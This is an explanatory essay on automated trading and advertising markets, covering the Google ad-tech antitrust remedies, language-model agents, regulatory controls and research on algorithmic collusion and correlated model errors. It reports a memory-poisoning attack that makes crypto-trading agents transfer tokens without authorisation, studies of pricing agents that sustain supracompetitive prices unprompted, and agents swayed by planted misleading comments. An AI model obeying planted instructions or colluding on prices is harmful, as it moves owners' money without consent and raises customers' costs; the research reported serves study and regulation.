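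News sites and other publishers that sell through open auctions have a stronger case for needing the data, but researchers disagree about how much it earns them. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled tracking cookies for a random selection of visitors to 500 large publishers, and the publishers' revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) analysed millions of transactions at one large media company and found that having a visitor's cookie raised revenue by only about 4%.

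Neither figure shows what would happen if tracking stopped everywhere. In Google's experiment, advertisers could move their money to visitors who still had cookies, which exaggerates the loss. The other result comes from a single company. If the true loss is near 4%, publishers could keep nearly all of their income without broadcasting anyone's location, and the practice survives mainly because no publisher or exchange wants to be the first to offer buyers less. If it is near 52%, readers' data funds much of the news they get for free, though few readers know how much their data is worth.

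### The owner of the auction

Auction rules do much to determine who gains from an automated market, and Google wrote the most important ones on the open web. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, ad exchanges and publishers' ad servers. Google held 91% of the ad server market, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. The government failed to prove a third monopoly, in networks for advertisers.

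*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists several policies through which Google favoured its own exchange, AdX. One was "Last Look", which let AdX see the best offer from rival exchanges before making its own. Suppose a rival offered $2.00 and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00. Without Last Look, the advertiser would have had to guess and might have bid $2.40. With it, AdX could win the slot for just over $2.00, and the publisher lost nearly 40 cents. Another policy, Unified Pricing Rules, stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which had been one of their few defences.

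Every program involved worked as its designers intended. DFP was supposed to serve publishers, but Google, which owned it, also ran the exchange and the tools through which many advertisers bought. The government presented evidence that whenever Google withdrew a policy its customers disliked, it found another way to favour itself.

The government wanted to break up the business, but on 2 September 2026 Brinkema declined to order it, calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She accepted most of the proposed limits on Google's conduct.

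| What the government asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google sells AdX | Refused |
| Google publishes the code for DFP's final auction as open source | Refused |
| Google sells the rest of DFP if other remedies fail | Refused |
| AdX and DFP work with rival tools, including the open-source header-bidding software Prebid | Ordered |
| Google's main buying tool stops favouring Google's own exchange and ad server | Ordered |
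| The restrictions last 15 years | Six years |

Google also agreed during the case to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

The remedies are not yet in force. On 2 October the two sides submitted a 41-page draft judgment with their rival wordings in square brackets, according to Rijo (2026), *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. The government wants Google to open its exchange to rival tools within 6 months, and Google wants 12. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The parties also disagree about access to data and the powers of a court-appointed monitor. The judge had not signed the draft when Rijo wrote on 6 October, and no signed version seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department may still appeal the court's refusal to order a breakup, according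 to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Even when it takes effect, the judgment will cover only display ads on the open web, not search, social media, mobile apps or streaming television. It also excludes DV360, Google's buying platform for large advertisers. The judgment will not change the rules for most machine-run advertising, which takes place outside open auctions.

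Opinions differ on whether limits on conduct can work while Google keeps all three roles. Brinkema thought they would help sooner than a breakup, which would have led to years of appeals, according to AdExchanger's *Google won't have to break up its ad tech business*. PubMatic, whose selling platform competes with AdX, told the same outlet that it expected to compete on equal terms. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's dominance to continue, along with what she sees as its effects on privacy, news and consumer prices. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over the same conduct in 2025. It considers the sale of part of the business the only real remedy, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

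The case is one of the better examples supporting the reassuring view. Although machines run the auction in a tenth of a second, a judge from outside the industry could examine it, find it unfair and order its owner to change the rules.

But one of Google's arguments against a breakup should worry anyone who takes the warning view seriously. Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules* reports the company's argument that its system handled 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working for consumers". The judge also wanted to avoid disruption. Montoya adds that the judge considered AI a possible threat to the stability of open-web advertising, which gave her another reason not to order a sale. In the production web scenario, people depend too much on the automated companies to stop them. Google's position is a mild version of that,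 since the court could still impose conditions, but reliance on the system had become an argument against forcing a sale.

The people who hold this power are Google's managers and shareholders. Neither the warning view nor the reassuring view covers this possibility in much depth, because both are mostly about people as a single group that either keeps control or loses it. American stock exchanges face a stronger check than Google because they have to file changes to their trading rules with the SEC. Google could change its auctions without asking anyone, and the legal correction has been slow. The government sued in January 2023, and the judge expects the remedies to take up to 15 months to put in place, so publishers are unlikely to see the full effect before the end of 2027.

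## What language-model agents add

The bidding programs on Google's exchange take part in billions of auctions, but they can buy only advertising space. A judge could change how they trade by giving orders to Google alone. A language-model agent with a browser and a budget could buy ad space, office chairs or a lawyer's time without anyone first building an exchange for it.

### What each kind of program can do

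| | Trading program | Ad bidder | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can buy | Securities on the venues its owner has connected | Impressions on connected exchanges | Anything on sale through a website, an account or a message |
| Information it can use | Mostly prices and orders | The bid request and records of past clicks and sales | The same data, plus news, contracts, emails and pictures |
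| Negotiating terms | Price and quantity | Price | Price, delivery, quality, guarantees and whatever else fits into words |
| Finding new counterparties | No, the exchange supplies them | No, the exchange supplies them | Can search for sellers and write to them |
| Writing its own tools | No | No | Can write and run code |
| Changing its strategy | New weights in a model that people designed | New bids, and sometimes new audiences, for a fixed goal | Can drop one plan and try a different kind |

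The last column describes what the technology allows an agent to do. An owner can remove most of these abilities by withholding the browser, the bank account or permission to run code, just as programmers limited what the Dutch trading programs could do.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* divides the history of financial automation into three stages, in which machines first applied rules, then made predictions, and now carry out whole workflows. A prediction program might estimate that a share will rise by 2%. An agent could turn that estimate into a proposal to buy, with a confidence score, a check on how easily the shares trade and an explanation based on recent news. The paper distinguishes this proposal from the order that reaches the market. Approval rules and limits come between the two, so two firms with identical agents can affect prices very differently.

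Language-model agents' ability to use ordinary text may matter as much as their tools. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a British industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets, describes a hypothetical case in which a client asks a dealer for a price. A language model searches the dealer's emails, call notes and trading records, finds that the client has done less business lately and missed agreed targets, and recommends a worse price. A conventional pricing program could not use those notes until someone turned them into numbers. The dealer might also struggle to explain the price change to the client.

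Attackers can also manipulate language-model agents through text. Fake orders can mislead a market maker's program, but it doesn't follow written instructions. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch regulator AFM, describes research on crypto-trading agents that store past messages as long-term memory. An attacker who plants instructions in that memory can get the agent to transfer tokens without authorisation, and the planted text continues to affect later decisions.

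### Why agents stay out of the fast loop

Companies that offer language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Prices vary a lot between models and change often, so $1 per million tokens and half a second for a short answer serve here as round figures. The strongest models generally cost more and take longer, while small ones can be much cheaper.

At that price, reading a bid request of 1,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent. The impression in the earlier example was worth $0.002, so reading the request would use up half of that. A bidder also has to consider many impressions for each one it wins. If it wins one in 20, it spends 2 cents on reading for every impression it buys, ten times what the impression is worth. Tokens would have to become 1,000 times cheaper to bring the cost of reading down to 1% of the impression's value. More expensive impressions don't help much,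 since one on streaming television at $30 CPM is worth only 3 cents.

The Trade Desk receives 20 million offers of ad space a second. If a language model read each one for a tenth of a cent, the total would be $20,000 a second, or $1.7 billion a day, about twice the daily revenue of the US internet advertising industry.

In advertising, time is less of a problem than cost. A half-second response is too slow for a typical auction but within Google's longest deadline, and a small model could answer sooner. On a stock exchange, time is the bigger problem. The average London race was worth about £2, far more than the tenth of a cent that a model's reading would cost, but the winners beat the first losers by only 5 to 10 microseconds. Half a second is at least 50,000 times as long. Even a model that answered instantly would lose if it ran in a data centre 10 kilometres from the exchange, because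 the signal would take 100 microseconds to get there and back.

Both problems almost disappear at the strategy level. Suppose an agent reviews the shoe company's campaign every hour, reading 50,000 tokens of results and adjusting the audience or the bidding rule. This costs $1.20 a day, or 0.12% of a $1,000 daily budget. A systematic fund that scores 3,000 companies every evening could have a model read 10,000 tokens about each for $30, and it wouldn't matter if this took an hour.

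An agent's work can still affect high-speed trading and bidding indirectly. A model can classify a web page once, and the bidding program can use the result for every visitor. An agent can also write a new trading rule, which runs at full speed without the agent. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund points out that generative AI can speed up coding strategies and testing them on past data. Firms can then deploy strategies sooner and withdraw them sooner if they fail.

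Faster testing can let more worthless strategies through. If one in 100 worthless strategies passes a test on past data by luck, a team that tests five a week lets one through about every 20 weeks. With agents that test 500 a week, the team lets through about five every week unless it makes the test stricter. The people who approve strategies therefore have more work to do as strategies arrive faster.

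Changes in order execution could also narrow the gap between the two levels. The AFM sees competition there moving from speed alone towards better models and more computing power. If that continues, slower and more elaborate models may be used closer to individual trades than these calculations suggest.

### Deals that nobody had automated

Trading programs depend on identical shares, and ad bidders depend on impressions that a standard message can describe. Most business deals are less uniform. For example, an agreement to buy 10 million impressions on a sports site at $12 per thousand is worth $120,000 and may include terms about dates, placement and rival brands. A language-model agent that used a million tokens to compare offers and exchange drafts would add a dollar to the cost.

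Agents could change small deals more than large ones. If a media buyer who earns $50 an hour spends two hours negotiating a $500 sponsorship with a local podcast, their time adds $100, or a fifth, to the cost. Many such deals never happen because they aren't worth anyone's time. An agent could make them worthwhile, so some of the trade it handles would be new rather than taken over from people.

Jochen Schlosser, the technology chief of the ad software company Adform, described a similar gap in streaming television. A mid-sized advertiser may want to buy there but not know which publishers to call, although its agency would. Schlosser argues in Rijo's *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (2026) that agents could help such advertisers find ad space, since much of the best supply never reaches the open market. Agents would still need common standards. Schlosser estimates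 that custom connections for deals with selling platforms take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 with a shared standard.

Finance has many markets of this kind. Investors often trade corporate bonds by asking a few dealers for a price, and some still do it by phone or chat. According to FMSB, firms are exploring software that turns such messages into trade tickets. The AFM describes a private equity firm that uses AI while selling a company to follow comparable deals, adapt its sales documents to different buyers and sort bidders' questions. This work doesn't require microsecond speed, and until recently it wasn't suited to software.

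### Use in trading

Language models appear to do little trading themselves. FMSB reported in February 2026 that generative AI was not known to be used in direct trading applications. Firms mostly used AI within larger systems, for tasks such as forecasting prices, estimating how easily a security would trade and recommending where to send an order.

In one of the review's illustrative case studies, a currency dealer's system collects news, central bank data and analysts' reports, and language models turn them into signals about market mood and the economy. Other models combine these signals with market data to predict prices and client demand. Trading algorithms then decide when and where to trade, and the system automatically checks each order against limits on price, size and total holdings before sending it. Because of the delay, the dealer keeps the language models' output several steps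 away from the market, which fits the arithmetic well.

Regulators give a similar account. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, help with coding and surveillance of their own trading. The AFM wrote in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that people usually still set the approvals and rules. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that, in a 2024 survey, 55% of the AI uses that British financial firms described involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

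These accounts are not fully independent. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, also said in a June 2026 speech that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but the published text, *Agents of change* (2026), cites FMSB's review as the evidence. The review relies on conversations with FMSB's members, who have an interest in showing that existing rules are enough. Nobody involved counted orders or trades. It is still plausible that agents rarely trade on their own, because a firm with fast, profitable programs has little reason to replace them with slower agents.

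That reason could weaken. The Bank of England found in 2025 that firms were already experimenting with strategies that could run with minimal human involvement. One obstacle was a shortage of good data on unusual market conditions, in which the models can behave unexpectedly. The Bank added in its 2026 report that firms may rely on AI more directly once it starts to beat older models in tests.

### Use in advertising

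An advertising agent starts from a campaign brief. According to Rijo's *Explaining agentic AI* (2026), it can then check what ad space is available, compare audiences and negotiate a price. A person usually still has to act before any money moves.

Two sets of rules for such agents are competing. IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) extend OpenRTB, so they keep its methods for targeting and for limiting repeat showings. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is more abstract and does not specify which system makes the purchase. Both cover finding and packaging ad space, negotiating and targeting. Schlosser told an interviewer in September 2026 that the two do largely the same job and that very little money passes through either. Adform sells software to buyers and sellers and has to pay engineers to support both standards, so Schlosser has reason to want fewer of them, though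 this gives him little reason to understate their use.

New products have arrived faster than evidence that anyone uses them. In September the selling platform Magnite opened television home screens, pause screens, podcasts and local stations to agencies' buying agents. It gave no figures for fees or volumes at launch, as Rijo notes in *AI buying agents gain Samsung, iHeartMedia and DIRECTV ad space via Magnite* (2026). *Sabio puts Gentoro AI agents into DSP campaign management workflows first* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the advertising company Sabio gave agents to its own campaign staff before giving brands or agencies access.

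Industry reports suggest that adoption has started slowly. MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) found some adoption in July but blamed a standards dispute for slowing it. In October, IBC's *Call my agent* reported that the television industry was still at the stage of experiments and efficiency gains. Schlosser attributes this to buyers, who "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance", such as a program that finds suitable ad space without a complicated menu.

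The large closed platforms don't need to wait for a shared standard, because they own both the ad space and the buying software. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that a business would eventually only have to state its objective and connect a bank account. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that Meta aimed to let advertisers create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. This target doesn't show how much advertisers use such tools, but Performance Max and Advantage+ already automate much of this work.

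With a standard such as AdCP, the shoe company could have its own agent compare many sellers. On a fully automated closed platform, it would keep the mandate but hand nearly all of the strategy to the firm it is buying from.

### What worries regulators

Breeden's main concern about agents in financial markets is that many of them could react to the same event in the same way. The Bank of England had said in 2025 that this could happen because firms might rely on a few models or data sets from the same suppliers, or might independently arrive at very similar designs. In a crisis, they could all try to sell at once.

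Even a weak resemblance between firms can matter. Suppose each of *N* firms typically buys or sells an amount *s* after some piece of news, and the average correlation between any two firms' trades is *ρ*. The typical size of their combined order is then

*s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

If 100 firms each trade $1 million and their choices are unrelated, their combined order is $10 million, because most purchases and sales cancel out. A correlation of 0.1, which is hard to notice in any two firms' records, raises it to $33 million. If all the firms do the same thing, it is $100 million.

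The Bank of England found that trading firms tend to develop their own prediction models, which provides some protection against this today. Few could build a large language model, however, so they would rely more on the same suppliers as language models took over more of the strategy. On the other hand, the Bank notes that AI may help firms manage risk better, and that funds that tailor their products to each client may trade less alike.

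Different models can also make the same mistake at the same time if they use the same information. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, and the rally ended when the White House denied the story. The AFM treats this as a feedback loop between trading models, but people also reacted to the post, and the AFM does not estimate how much of the movement came from programs.

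Unpredictable outputs are a separate difficulty. The Bank's 2026 report notes that the behavior of more autonomous systems is hard to anticipate or reliably limit in markets where economic relationships can change quickly. Payment systems have a similar problem because they need legally certain outcomes, and a language model's outputs are probabilistic.

In its 2025 report, the Bank went further and suggested that a model might learn that market stress increases its profits and then act to make stress more likely. It also said that models might collude without any manager intending it, a concern Adrian shares. Researchers have begun to test how far learning programs and language models behave in these ways. The Bank is helping to run one such experiment, Project Logos, in which agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

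Breeden concludes that regulators have to ask whether they can observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium reached the same view at their June 2026 meeting. They distinguished problems that spread within minutes, such as an outage at a shared supplier, from errors that build up slowly across firms. These slower errors may be visible only to someone who can compare many firms' records, which no single firm can do.

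### Why nobody expects a person to approve everything

Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions is unlikely to be realistic. A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision can make 960 in an eight-hour day, so the shoe company would need more than 200 people to approve its 200,000 daily impressions.

Agents at the strategy level make fewer decisions, but each takes longer to check. Suppose an agency runs 500 campaigns and each campaign's agent takes 40 steps a day. Spending 30 seconds approving each step would occupy 21 people full-time, and 30 seconds is not enough to read a contract. Staff under that pressure would probably start approving steps without reading them. In its pricing example, FMSB similarly warns that a trader may come to rely on the model's summaries without applying judgement.

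The consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the actions of the system around it. In an ad campaign, the model could suggest any bid, but a simple program would refuse anything above $15 CPM or outside the daily budget. People would set those limits beforehand and approve only rare or irreversible steps, such as a year-long contract. Stock exchanges and brokers already work this way, and their limits have the same weakness: they stop extreme actions but not a long series of small mistakes that each stay within the limits.

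### Which exchange controls carry over

On an exchange, most of the old controls still work because they act on the orders themselves. A price band stops a $50 share from trading at $40, whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model sent the order. Controls are harder to apply where agents bargain over goods that are all different.

| Control | Agents on an exchange | Agents bargaining over varied goods |
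|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Works as before | Can cap spending but can't judge the terms of a contract |
| Price band | Works as before | Has no recent price for an identical good to start from |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Works as before | Has no venue that all the deals pass through |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders | Stops the agent but leaves its contracts and messages in place |
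| Testing | Harder, because outputs vary | Harder still, because situations vary too |
| Cancelling trades | Works as before | Rarely possible after someone has used a service |
| Record of trades | Shows what happened but not why | Scattered across private messages in many formats |

A price band needs a reference price, such as an average of recent trades. No such average exists for a wedding caterer's quote, which depends on the date, the menu and the number of guests. A buyer's agent could compare several quotes and reject an outlier. That would protect one buyer, but it would not slow down a market in which every agent is paying too much.

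Circuit breakers also need someone with the authority to stop all trading. Adrian warns that breakers and kill switches may work less well in private and fragmented markets, where they could matter more as automation spreads. The nearest substitutes for an exchange are probably the banks and card networks that carry agents' payments. They could refuse large payments or pause an agent's account. But pausing payments doesn't cancel what the agent has already promised, and it could leave honest sellers unpaid.

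If thousands of agents depend on one company's model, that company could also switch them all off in an emergency, though the same dependence makes an outage dangerous. Regulators would have to decide who may order such a shutdown, and it would not stop agents whose models run on their owners' computers.

Kill switches are simplest for a program that can only place orders. An agent may have emailed suppliers, signed up for services or started other agents, so its owner needs a list of everything to shut down. The AFM proposes that every agent able to place orders have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it, and that any agent created by another agent inherit its creator's regulatory status. This would extend the present system, under which the SEC knew which broker to question after Knight's failure.

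Firms can in principle test language-model agents, as European law already requires for trading algorithms, but a supplier may update its model after a firm has tested it. The consortium's members pointed out that different parts of an AI system can change independently, so firms have to test the parts as well as the whole. The AFM wants firms that use self-learning algorithms to record every version, retraining, change of objective and human intervention. Those records would help investigators after a failure but would not make the next output more predictable.

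The AFM also considers whether agents might bypass exchanges. Brokers and exchanges currently keep agents from reaching the market directly. If agents began trading securities with one another through another channel, the arrangement might legally count as a trading venue and need a licence. European regulators would have to find the venue before they could enforce that rule, and no similar rule covers agents that trade podcasts or catering.

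### Is it only faster delegation?

A sceptic can accept the comparison table and still think little has changed. The shoe company has long been able to hire an agency whose staff look for publishers, read contracts, negotiate terms and change the plan when it fails. Those staff can do many kinds of work and are sometimes unpredictable, and nobody can inspect their reasoning directly. The company controls them through a budget, a brief, a contract and the threat to hire another agency. If a language model does the same work under the same brief, the marketing director still holds the mandate.

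The evidence from trading and advertising mostly supports this reply. Firms that use language models use them for research, coding and help with campaigns, within limits that people set. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* calls this arrangement "bounded autonomy" and expects it to prevail in the near term. FMSB argues that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of a task rather than the technique, and that collusion between AI agents is in principle no different from collusion between two human traders.

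The sceptic is right that the mandate stays where it was, but the comparison with an agency is weaker in two other respects. First, a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas media buyers' mistakes vary. Second, agency staff earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on whether the economy still needs people's work, and an agent that replaces the agency removes some of that need even if it obeys the marketing director perfectly.

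Competition could also make human review of strategy more expensive. Suppose a trading idea loses half its remaining value every month as rivals discover it. A firm that spends a week reviewing the idea gives up about 15% of its value, which may be worth it to avoid a disaster. If rivals' agents find the same idea sooner and its value halves every two days, a week of review costs the firm 91% of that value. The firm could then keep the review only by giving up most of the profit, a choice trading firms once faced with individual orders.

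## How learning programs and language-model agents behave in markets

A firm can review every change to its own agent's strategy and still miss problems that arise only when the agent interacts with other firms' programs. The best-studied of these problems is high prices that nobody agreed to set. Economists first found such prices in programs much simpler than language models.

### How two programs keep a price high

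Two online shops sell the same headphones, and a program at each shop sets a high or a low price every day. A shop's daily profit depends on both prices:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop prices high | $10 | $2 |
| Shop prices low | $15 | $6 |

On any single day, the shops are in the same prisoner's dilemma as trading firms buying speed, and competition should push both down to earning $6. But they face each other again the next day. If one shop cuts its price and both then charge the low price for two days, it earns $15 + $6 + $6 = $27 over three days. It would have earned $30 by leaving its price alone. One day of retaliation would not be enough to deter the cut, because the shop would earn $21 over two days instead of $20. Once retaliation lasts long enough, cutting the price no longer pays, and customers keep paying the high price.

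Programs can learn this without anyone writing it into them. In a simple method called Q-learning, the program keeps a table of estimates. Each cell holds the long-run profit it expects from setting a certain price in a certain situation, such as after a day when both shops priced high. The program updates a cell each time it uses it:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow's situation)

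Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives tomorrow's profit relative to today's. With δ at 0.95, keeping prices high forever is worth $10 / 0.05 = $200, and a cut followed by two days of retaliation is worth about $197.60. If the program overestimates the value of a cut at $204 and α is 0.1, one punished cut lowers the estimate to about $203.36. After ten punished cuts, the estimate is below $200, and the program leaves its price high.

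Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices, used only the previous round as input and was trained only to maximize profit. The pairs' profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the old level over several rounds. For groups of four, the profit figure was still 56%.

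The usual objection is that the programs learned very slowly. In the main version of the experiment they needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which at one price a day is more than 2,300 years. With 15 prices for each shop, a program faces 225 situations and has 3,375 cells to fill, while its rival's behaviour keeps changing. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet rivals it had never practised against. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such programs. The experiment's market was also unusually stable, with no new competitors and no shifts in demand.

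Evidence from petrol stations gives the result some support. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020) studied German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how those stations set prices. In areas with two stations, profit margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. However, the researchers never saw the software, so they could not check how it worked.

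People can do the same thing without software. In 1994 Christie and Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at a quarter of a dollar or more. The dealers' firms later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

### Securities traders that hold back

Informed traders in a securities market can collude by trading less than they would if they competed. If two speculators know that a $50 share is worth $54, both want to buy, but heavy buying raises the price and reveals what they know. Together they earn the most if both buy slowly, though each is tempted to buy faster than the other.

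Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced these speculators with learning programs. According to Yang's (2025) workshop slides, the programs use Q-learning and repeatedly play a standard game of informed trading. They end up earning more than competing speculators would, although they never communicate. Dou and colleagues found that this happens in two ways, depending on the market.

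When there is little random trading, the programs monitor the price for signs that a speculator has traded too aggressively. If the price moves more than restrained trading would explain, they respond by trading aggressively for a while, much as the headphone shops retaliated against each other. This strategy fails in a noisy market, where random orders can move the price as much as an aggressive speculator can.

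In noisier markets the programs trade with restraint because of a fault in how they learn. For example, aggressive buying might be equally likely to earn $30 or lose $10, an average gain of $10, while restrained buying always earns $6. A program that loses on its first few aggressive trades underestimates what they earn and hardly tries them again, so it never corrects the estimate. A program that gains on its first few keeps buying aggressively and soon corrects its overestimate. The errors that last therefore mostly favour restraint, and programs that learn in the same way all end up restrained without punishing one another. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, attributes this to "homogenized learning biases".

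Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers say there was no agreement or intent. The dispute is partly about language, but it matters in court because American antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Programs that reach the same result without one might break no rule. Other traders would still be worse off, because prices would contain less information and the speculators' extra profit would come from those traders.

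It is unclear how far this applies to real exchanges. The Dutch regulator found no reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, at the high-frequency firms it surveyed in 2022. The simulated markets also had no new entrants that could profit by trading aggressively where everyone else holds back.

### Language models set prices

The slow-learning objection applies much less to language-model agents, because they are already trained on vast amounts of text, including much about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 agents the same kind of pricing problem that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent read the recent prices and profits, wrote notes to itself and set its next price. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs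 of agents had settled on prices well above the competitive level.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. A manager could choose between the two versions without realising that the choice affects what customers pay. The researchers also found similar behaviour in auctions, which makes the result more relevant to the market for online ads.

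A newer paper, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), tested how easily such high prices break down. The comparison is with the prices that competing sellers would set if they met only once:

| Number of patient language-model sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Three sellers reached higher prices than two but took longer to settle. The effect almost disappeared with five sellers, and it weakened when some agents gave less weight to future profit than others. When language-model agents faced Q-learning programs, the two never sustained high prices in 1,000 rounds, because the Q-learning programs could not interpret the language-model agents' attempts to cooperate.

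These results suggest that collusion is a small danger in an ad auction with dozens of independent bidders. It could be more serious where a few firms dominate, as in the London speed races, where six firms accounted for most of the wins and losses. The same is true of the small local markets that agents may open up, such as a town with three wedding caterers. A mixture of old and new programs would offer some protection, but that protection would fade if every seller moved to language models.

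High prices alone don't prove agents are colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices. Human volunteers reliably reach an efficient outcome in such markets, but the models did so only partly, and the smallest one came closest. If models set high prices even when competing, a high price could be the result of clumsy trading rather than collusion. A better test is to force one seller to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate, as Calvano and colleagues did.

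Sellers can also collude by dividing up products instead of competing over them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models decided how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products among themselves. Some division is normal when each firm can make a different product more cheaply. It harms customers when a firm stays out of a market it could profitably enter so that its rival will stay out of another.

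### Copying others and thinking alike

Traders can all sell at once because they copy one another or because they separately reach the same conclusion. Language models seem less likely than people to copy other traders, but more likely to reach the same conclusion separately.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested copying. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of uncertain value. Each participant received a private clue about the value and could see what earlier participants had done. A trader who ignores the clue and follows the crowd is herding. Four language models took the professionals' places, with these results:

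| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private clue | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that ignored the clue because of others' trades | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did ignore their clue, they tended to trade against the crowd. They relied on the clue too much, since other people's trades can also contain useful information. With guidance on how to maximise profit, they followed the crowd when that was the best choice, though still not readily. The clues were colours, and when the researchers made red mean good news and green bad news, the models made very few rational decisions.

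This experiment gave each trader separate information. In a real market, thousands of agents might read the same news and interpret it with the same model. Ross, So and colleagues studied that danger in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. They compared the remaining trades for all 21 pairs of models and found that they were more alike in pairs that scored higher on general capability tests.

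Only the unrelated part of these trades cancels out when more models join, as in the earlier example of 100 firms trading on the same news. The variance of the models' average remaining trade could not fall below 0.010, roughly half the 0.021 of a single model, no matter how many models there were.

Similar reasoning among language models does no harm if it is correct. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely. In markets with only language models, the price was off by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

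Then every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. As more agents traded, the price tracked the true value less closely, and the error reached five to seven times the baseline. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% with harmless comments. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily models follow bad advice. Real traders would also see some people disagree, and each simulated market contained copies of only one model.

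### Ten forecasters that count as one

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The estimate is good only if the traders' mistakes are somewhat independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each with $100, traded on which of two answers was correct for each of 50 quiz questions.

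The correlation between any two copies' mistakes was about 0.70. The number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten copies, this comes to about 1.4. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Forty copies did no better than five because the formula's result can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4, however large *N* becomes.

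Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. They compared a small and a larger version of the same open model before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one, whose accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%. It would be sensible for a single firm to choose the more accurate version, even though a market full of such models has less variety.

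The quiz probably exaggerates the problem, because its questions are about common misconceptions that many models have learned from the same texts. But models also make similar errors when forecasting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, so someone who consults three models learns little more than someone who consults one. The human forecasters in the same study were considerably more accurate than the best model.

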